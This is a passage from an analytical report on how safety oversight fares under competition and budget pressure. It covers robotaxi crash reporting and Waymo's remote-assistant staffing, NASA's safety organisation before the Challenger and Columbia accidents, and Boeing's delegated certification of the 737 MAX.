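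Tesla's injury count also includes only crashes in which its own car made the first contact, as Tesla Mag explains in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). In one excluded crash, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary Tesla taxi, and an occupant of the striking vehicle went to hospital. Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused is reasonable as a measure of fault, but readers will probably take "zero injured" to mean that nobody was hurt.

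Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. The counter on Tesla's page showed 3.6 million on 25 October. To reach 10 million without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average about 170,000 miles a day, more than twice its pace in late October, which is possible given how fast it was growing.

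A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Tesla long asked the agency to black out its crash descriptions, which became readable only in spring 2026. By November the agency's database held 43 reports on Tesla's taxis, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph, according to an Electrek analysis relayed in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). Most of the crashes were evidently slight, but Tesla's taxis drive mainly at low speeds in limited areas, and the same software might do worse on faster roads.

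Tesla still withholds its accounts of four Cybercab crashes in September 2026, all with a test driver on board. One happened at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two of the four caused minor injuries.

At least five of Tesla's taxi crashes happened after remote staff had taken control, according to *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, a UA.News article relaying Electrek. In July 2025 the monitor in an Austin car could not get it to move and asked for help. The remote operator sped up, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barrier at 9 mph. The other three crashes were with a tree stump, a parked SUV and a rubbish skip, the last two at about 1 mph or less. Tesla does not disclose how many times its staff have taken control, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five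 is a lot.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo told Senator Markey that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The assistants give advice but do not drive the cars. A trained team in the United States can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, but Waymo said in February 2026 that the team had never done so outside training.

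Markey criticised the use of overseas staff because they need only a local driving licence and because their connection takes 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The licence seems the more serious problem, since assistants have to interpret American road rules, including the one about school buses. The extra tenth of a second matters much less when the car they are advising has already stopped.

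The staffing figure also sets an upper limit on the number that Waymo would not disclose. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 1,680 hours a day, or about 34 minutes for each of 3,000 cars. If every car were on the road all day and each assistant helped one car at a time, the average car could receive help at most 2.3% of the time. Cruise's cars needed it 2–4% of the time in 2023. Waymo's fleet had grown past 4,000 by December 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk*, but the company's February figure does not show whether the number of assistants grew with it.

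### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, according to a passage quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). A March 2026 version of Waymo's safety page breaks down crashes with any reported injury, a broader category.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
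| Between vehicles at junctions | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 102 | 57 | 44% |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | 96% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 44 | 10 | 78% |
| Secondary crash | 35 | 11 | 69% |
| Motorcycle | 31 | 6 | 81% |
| All others | 13 | 3 | 78% |

The totals are 645 and 111, a reduction of about 83%. Front-to-rear crashes make up half of those that remain.

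Waymo chose the benchmark, and another choice would make the gap between its cars and human drivers smaller. Waymo runs taxis, and taxi drivers may be better than average. Another post on DSHR's Blog cites a study of accident records in one city, which found that taxi drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. Lowering the human crash rates by a third would cut the reduction in injury crashes from 83% to about 74%, and in serious-injury crashes from 94% to about 91%, both still very large.

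Other limits are harder to adjust for. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 220 million miles is too few to conclude much about deaths. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car illegally passes a school bus or blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. And because it measures the cars and their remote staff together, it cannot show how many remote assistants the service needs, so Waymo's record does not justify hiring fewer of them.

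Even with these limits, Waymo has much stronger evidence than its two rivals had when they removed their operators. But most of that evidence comes from miles driven after Waymo removed its own operators, so it could not have guided that decision. The 2020 count better reflects what Waymo knew at the time.

### When many cars call at once

On an ordinary day, a company can cut its remote staff a long way before passengers notice. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, if each car calls for help once every four hours and each call takes two minutes, the calls keep 25 people busy on average. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and 600 cars called at the same moment, a staff of about that size could not answer them all at once, even if everyone were free.

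| Assistants on duty | Cars per assistant | Average wait, ordinary day | Average wait, power cut | Longest wait, power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | Almost none | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 70 | 43 | Almost none | 7.6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | 6 seconds | 19 minutes | 38 minutes |

If 600 cars request help at once and each request takes two minutes, 70 assistants can help the first 70 cars immediately, but the last 40 wait 16 minutes. Cutting the staff from 200 to 30 adds only about six seconds to the ordinary wait, so a manager looking at a normal month's figures would see little difference. In a power cut, the same change leaves some cars stopped in the road for over half an hour, where they could block an ambulance.

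Waymo had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a large power cut hit San Francisco. The company explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the number of requests without adding staff, and relies more on the software's decisions.

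A company that relies on remote staff instead of a safety operator in each car has to decide how severe an emergency to staff for. The people it keeps for emergencies are idle on most days, so cutting them is an obvious way to save money when a rival is lowering its fares.

### Rules on remote operators

No US federal standard governs remote assistance. Markey's staff found no limit on delay, no required qualifications for remote staff and no rule about where they work. Under the crash-reporting order, companies must report whether a remote operator was in control, which is how Tesla's five crashes became public, but the order does not cover interventions that end without a crash. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a communication link to the car and a remote operator with the right class of driving licence.

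A 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, limits remote assistants to giving information and advice and leaves the driving to the software. Compliance is voluntary, and Tesla's remote driving falls outside its definition of remote assistance. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate how companies use remote staff, and he said he was preparing a bill to restrict the practice, according to Carrier Management (2026). No federal rule currently prevents a company from doubling the number of cars per assistant or requires it to disclose the change.

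## NASA's safety staff before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA, the US space agency, let its safety organisation weaken before both Space Shuttle accidents. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

NASA's history, unlike the car companies', also allows a comparison of the same organization under different degrees of competition. The agency first raced the Soviet Union, then faced pressure from paying customers, and finally had no serious rival.

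### Twenty-four flights a year

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reported in June 1986. It traced the schedule pressure to July 1982, when NASA finished its test flights and began to treat the Shuttle as "operational". An early plan called for a flight every week. NASA flew only nine missions in 1985, when it was projecting 24 a year by 1990, and the commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986. A National Academies assessment after the accident estimated that the three remaining Shuttles could sustain eight to ten flights a year.

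NASA had promised cheap, routine access to space, and each extra flight lowered the average cost per flight. It also launched communications satellites for paying customers. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for the same business, but the commission attributed the pressure to NASA's commitments to its customers and did not mention any rival's launch dates. When a customer asked to move a satellite to another flight, NASA generally agreed, and it never charged the penalties it was entitled to. One such request changed the main cargo on four flights.

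The schedule left the people preparing each flight little spare time. In some departments at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, overtime reached almost 28%, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident with liquid oxygen on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned launch. NASA held Challenger's flight readiness review on 15 January, while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, staff finished inspecting that flight's booster rockets and found damage to the type of seal whose failure destroyed Challenger later that month.

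### The "silent safety program"

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency. Of his 20 staff, one spent 25% of his time on those aspects of the Shuttle and another spent 10%.

Most safety staff worked at NASA's field centres, where the main problem was a lack of independence. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Johnson Space Center in Houston had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's equipment.

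Marshall's safety workforce also shrank as the number of flights rose. More flights produced more faults to track, and NASA had to understand each one before the next launch, but it apparently expected routine flights to need less checking. The commission did not quantify Marshall's cuts.

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the Shuttle's boosters. NASA found one case of hot gas damaging or leaking past an O-ring on the first nine flights, then found such problems on more than half of the next 16, including Challenger's. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, told the commission that his staff had the data, and that it "just jumps off the page at you" when properly assembled.

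A larger safety staff might have spotted the trend, but some of the failures had little to do with its size. Marshall kept listing the joint in its problem reports as having a backup seal, although NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not rely on that seal. In 1983 Johnson's safety director submitted a rule change that ended the centres' duty to report most problems to the Shuttle programme's managers. He later said the old requirements were unproductive once the Shuttle was operational.

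NASA also had a formal way to stop a launch, but it failed. After severe seal damage on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which barred each launch until someone resolved or waived the problem. He waived it every time, and nobody told the senior managers who approved launches about the constraint.

### The teleconference

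On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold stiffens rubber, so the O-rings in the booster joints might seal too slowly. The worst leakage of hot gas past the O-rings had occurred on the coldest previous launch, when they were at 53°F (12°C).

According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy by telephone at 8.45 that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy disagreed. He argued that a joint had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, which suggested that temperature was not the cause, and that O-rings had sealed at 30°F in a test rig, though not in a real booster joint. He also objected to Thiokol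 creating a new launch rule the night before a launch. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

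Instead, Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended the launch.

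Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove whether the seals would fail or hold, so the outcome depended on which side had to supply the proof.

No safety representative took part in the call, because nobody had thought to invite one. The team that managed the countdown had no safety representative either. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument over the seals, which he considered settled at his level.

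The commission thought that senior managers would very probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed it, although hindsight may have influenced his testimony. A safety officer with direct access to Aldrich could have passed on the engineers' objections. A Marshall safety officer would have been in a much weaker position, because Marshall's safety staff reported to Hardy's superior.

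Hardy thought the discussion was normal and that anyone could speak. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that later accounts of the accident have been dominated by the commission's explanation that Marshall's managers communicated poorly. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, so any pressure that night came from inside the programme.

### Cuts in the 1990s

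After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a central safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that each field centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. President Reagan also largely ended commercial launches on the Shuttle, and more than 20 communications satellites moved to private rockets, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. NASA therefore stopped competing for those customers.

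In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed following the Challenger accident, NASA set out to cut the Shuttle's budget by 3–5% a year, partly because of a perception that the extra inspections had made the safety programme bloated. NASA also lost its best argument for more money when the Cold War ended. Over the following decade the Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the workforce shrank with it.

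| Year | NASA staff on the Shuttle | Of whom at headquarters | Contractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 120 | 26,310 | 30,091 |
| 1995 | 2,959 | 62 | 22,387 | 25,346 |
| 1997 | 2,195 | 20 | 17,281 | 19,476 |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 10 | 16,291 | 18,068 |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 12 | 15,744 | 17,462 |

The total Shuttle workforce fell by 42%, and NASA's own Shuttle staff fell by 55%. These figures cover all roles, so they don't show how many of the lost jobs were in safety. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had eliminated safety posts and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

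NASA also handed much of the remaining checking to contractors. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle mature and reliable. It recommended using a single main contractor and shrinking the safety organisation "without reducing safety". In October 1996 NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, which took over many inspections that NASA employees had done. The arrangement resembled delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing employees did for the 737 MAX.

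The contractor could earn performance fees only if it met safety conditions, but those fees partly rewarded on-time launches, and it kept 35% of any savings. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, had warned President Clinton in 1995 that NASA was dismantling a system in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work.

Others thought the cuts were safe. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had made the early savings mainly by becoming more efficient. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that had criticised Kraft's report, concluded that the new arrangements had not created unacceptable risks. The Shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents.

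A series of close calls led NASA to commission another review in 1999. The review team warned that the programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. By early 2000 NASA had decided that the cuts had gone too far, and planned to hire several hundred people at its human spaceflight centres.

### A fixed date and a foam strike

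The Shuttle programme was under pressure to deliver a space station module called Node 2 on schedule. The board called the deadline artificial and the pressure intense. But the deadline cannot explain most of the staff cuts, because budget cuts had already reduced the workforce. About 84% of the fall in staff between 1993 and 2002 had happened by 1997, before the first American part of the station was in orbit.

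During Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing, but programme managers thought of foam strikes as a maintenance problem and decided they did not need any. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble, but the accident investigation board found that this was not true in practice and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis.

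Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress that NASA's safety organisation was "on paper, perfect" but short of staff (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In 2002, a task force had warned NASA that no truly independent safety body had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that a launch require three "keys", one of them held by such a body.

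### Did the Moon race cut safety staff?

The Rogers Commission described NASA's safety programme during and after the Moon landings as extensive, with overlapping checks, and dated its decline to the years between then and 1986. This suggests that NASA did not make its deepest cuts to safety staff in the 1960s, when it was trying to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. If racing reduces safety staff, the deepest cuts should have come then. The commission gave no staff numbers for the 1960s, so its account doesn't show how much the staff grew or shrank.

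The space race also brought in money. In 2002 dollars, NASA's budget was $24.7 billion in 1965 and $10.1 billion in 1975. Congress increased oversight during the race by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, but only after a fire during a launch-pad test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967. The fire shows that a well-funded programme could still be dangerous.

The US Navy similarly limited how deep its submarines could dive until independent reviewers had recertified them. It began this programme in 1963, two months after losing the submarine Thresher, at a tense stage of the Cold War.

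Falling budgets do not fully explain the loss of safety staff either. NASA's budget was about 16% larger in 1985 than in 1975, after inflation, yet Marshall was losing safety staff in the early 1980s while the number of flights rose. In the 1960s, competition with the Soviet Union had led Congress to fund growth across the agency. In the 1980s, customers wanted more flights from much the same workforce, and by the 1990s NASA no longer had such a rival or the extra funding that competition had brought. NASA's record therefore fits the view that safety staffing suffers when work or ambition outgrows funding. Competition can cause this, but it can also bring in enough money to prevent it.

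### The independent technical authority

The Columbia board's main organisational remedy was a technical authority outside the Shuttle programme, with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers of them. The board also wanted an independent organisation to oversee safety at every level. Under such a system, Mulloy would have needed approval for each of his six waivers from someone who was not responsible for the launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, whom Warwick quoted in FlightGlobal.

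One of the board's models was the Navy's reactor programme, where a separate division sets operating limits for the crews of nuclear-powered ships. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

NASA created an independent engineering body before it resumed flights in July 2005, according to btw.media. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations required for its return to flight. On that first flight, another large piece of foam came off the tank, and NASA paused flights for a further redesign.

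The Shuttle flew 22 times from then until it retired in 2011 and did not lose another crew. That is weak evidence that the authority worked. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of completing 22 flights without one was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned the tank, so any improvement in safety may not have come from the new authority.

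## Boeing's internal reviewers on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve each new airliner before airlines can use it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. Boeing employees did this work on the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

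*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how Boeing and the FAA approved the plane. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records. It is openly critical of Boeing and the FAA, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and documents.

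### How the FAA delegates its findings

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The agency set up its current system of delegated certification in 2005 and admitted Boeing to it in 2009. Under this system, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees, who make many of the findings.

Suppose a Boeing engineer designs a part and writes an analysis showing that it will not jam. A colleague in the unit, called an "authorized representative" during the MAX programme, checks the analysis and signs it if it meets the rule. The signature has the same force as an FAA official's.

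The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 study of Boeing's unit by outside and government experts, explains that a person who makes findings in the unit is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays that person's salary, and a Boeing supervisor can influence their career. Safety staff at NASA's field centres were in a similar position, without the legal separation.

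The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. For the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of employees in the FAA's certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

The committee also found several cases in which authorized representatives knew of important safety information and did not pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing.

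### The race with Airbus

Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo in December 2010, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred an entirely new aircraft, which might arrive towards the end of the decade.

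That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, phoned his counterpart at Boeing to warn that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, according to a New York Times report that the committee cites. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. On 20 July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing was now prepared to build. Boeing formally launched the new model on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

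Boeing reversed its decision within about seven months, after a rival's launch and a customer's ultimatum. This is much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than there is for Uber. Re-engining was also cheaper, at about $3 billion compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, by one industry analyst's estimate.

Competition explains why Boeing chose to update the 737, but it does not fully explain what happened to the safety review. Airbus was competing with its own re-engined aircraft and had no comparable disaster, although it had a head start. Boeing also had enough money for reviewers. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. NASA cut its Shuttle workforce as its budget fell, whereas Boeing was trying to save time.

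### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off the schedule. Boeing made this a central aim of the programme and offered a short computer course instead. It promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots might need to practise could therefore make the MAX harder to sell.

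One such feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. This could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

In 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training, and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Indonesian crash. Lion Air, the airline in that crash, had considered simulator training for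 its MAX pilots in 2017, but Boeing staff persuaded it not to.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Engineers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be. This classification determines how rare the failure must be and how closely reviewers must analyse it.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margin, heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
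| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. This was fairly easy to defend at first, because MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed. It also needed signals from two kinds of sensor, one for the angle at which the wings met the air and one for the force of the manoeuvre.

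Boeing also based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept both the assumption and the classification.

In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed. Boeing let it act there without requiring the second kind of sensor, and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and two uncorrected movements could push the tail to about its limit.

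Boeing's engineers reviewed the change and kept the classification, partly because the tail has less effect at low speed. Their simulator tests reproduced the tail's movement but not the false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor would also cause. A crew would have to diagnose the problem while dealing with all three.

The safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA still described the weaker version of MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign, but its certification engineers later told the transport department's inspector general that they had not known. By then the FAA had also delegated the assessment to Boeing's unit. The FAA staff who could have questioned the classification therefore lacked the figures they needed.

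Forkner apparently did not have the details of the MCAS redesign either. He had asked the FAA to drop MCAS from the manual on the day that senior Boeing managers approved the redesign. In November 2016, after seeing the stronger version in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS depended on a single sensor, and employees raised the problems of faulty sensor data and repeated activation in June 2016. The committee concluded that Boeing either dismissed these concerns or failed to address them properly. A larger review staff might have made little difference, because the company already had people who understood the risk. It lacked a reviewer who heard their concerns, knew the current design, and was independent enough to insist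 on a new classification.

The training promise made the mistake worse. Boeing had rated a false activation of the system as manageable because it expected pilots to respond quickly, but it withheld the system's name and purpose from them.

The day before the Indonesian crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what to do, and the crew switched off power to the tail's motor and landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day's crew had no such help, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. In the Ethiopian crash, another faulty sensor triggered it four times in about six minutes.

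### The 2016 survey of Boeing's reviewers

In November 2016, as the MAX neared approval, Boeing surveyed the authorized representatives in its airliner business. The committee reports that 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing ran the survey itself, so some employees may have hesitated to admit to pressure, though those who had felt it may have been keener to answer. The survey covered the whole airliner business, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX programme alone. A single survey also cannot show whether competition with Airbus had increased the pressure, or how often pressure changed a finding. Even if reviewers rarely gave way, the second figure is troubling, because a regulator that relies on reviewers to report interference will miss many cases if more than a quarter of them are afraid to report it.

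FAA rules already required Boeing to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting its reviewers' findings. The agency had also seen signs that the rule was not working. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve a series of enforcement cases, and the FAA barred the two most senior people in Boeing's review unit from advocating for the company.

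### The case for delegation

The strongest argument for delegation is that Boeing's employees know its aircraft better than the FAA's engineers could. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a View from the Wing blog post that supports the practice, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA has historically assigned fewer than 100 engineers directly to the company. If those engineers made every finding themselves, they would have to take much longer or check much less carefully. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate.

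Defenders of delegation also point to the accident record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death. The FAA was expanding delegation during much of this period, so delegation evidently did not cause a general collapse in safety.

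The accident record is much weaker evidence about new designs. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance reduce accidents too, and most flights in any year use aircraft that have long been in service. The FAA's figures for US airlines also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

The same problem had appeared earlier with Boeing's 787, which regulators grounded worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires that killed no one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's review had not caught the omission.

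The 787 case also shows that FAA checks can fail. The committee found that senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash happened about three months after the estimate.

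The evidence supports delegating routine work to people who know the aircraft well. Delegating the assessment of a new system that can push an airliner's nose down is much harder to justify, particularly when the reviewers' employer has promised customers that the system will not require simulator training.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than the estimated price of designing a new aircraft. Boeing underestimated the danger, so the prospect of such a loss did not lead it to protect passengers.

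### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a delegated reviewer's work and allows the FAA to fine those who do. Reviewers must report interference, and the FAA must approve each new member of a company's review unit. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including ones that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, as MCAS did.

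The law also required an expert panel to examine how well Boeing's arrangements worked. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven employee surveys, and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. They published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024.

Boeing's unit then had more than 1,000 members. In 2021 the company moved the unit's management away from the engineers who designed aircraft, and in 2022 it appointed a neutral adviser whom members could consult about problems at work. The panel thought these changes had reduced opportunities for interference, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Ordinary company supervisors also took part in the annual audits of reviewers' findings.

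Some of the reorganisation was not followed in practice. Engineers in the unit told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Others said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or they were given assignments they had not requested. Boeing gave the panel no measurements showing whether its reforms worked.

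These interviews do not show how common retaliation was, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But the panel could identify a weakness without finding widespread retaliation. Under the 2020 law, a supervisor who threatens a reviewer risks a fine, but it is much harder to prove that a slightly smaller pay rise was punishment.

The panel also found that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing's 2022 annual bonus award for executives. Some FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both Boeing's reviewers and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. Having the FAA employ the reviewers would not have solved that problem.

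The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### Boeing's delegated powers in 2025 and 2026

After the crashes, the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA began issuing these certificates itself for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production defects, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's unit kept its other delegated work.

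In August 2023, FAA officials tried to return to Boeing the power to sign certificates for new aircraft. View from the Wing recounts that the transport department's inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. FAA inspectors had been signing the certificates for every new MAX, so their final check had not caught the fault in that aircraft either.

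In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all of the certificates (FAA, 2026). It said its inspectors would keep auditing production and spend more of their time on earlier stages of manufacturing.

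Alternating weeks was a sensible test and gave far better evidence than three inspections. However, Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching for differences, so the results may not predict how they will behave once nobody is comparing them, or when Boeing is late with deliveries. The comparison also covered only whether Boeing had built each aircraft correctly. It would not have caught the fault in the original MCAS, which was in the design that Boeing's reviewers and the FAA had approved. Design approval for new versions, such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10, is separate, and the July 2026 decision does not let Boeing approve those designs on its own.

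## Crew cuts in airlines, railways and nuclear plants

Boeing's reviewers did their work before the MAX carried passengers. Aircraft and train crews are also a safeguard, and their employers pay for them on every trip. Airlines have cut flight crews from three people to two, and some railways have cut train crews from two to one. The main change in the US nuclear industry was that utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. Accident or safety records from all three industries can help show whether smaller crews or stronger competition made them more dangerous.

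### From three people to two on the flight deck

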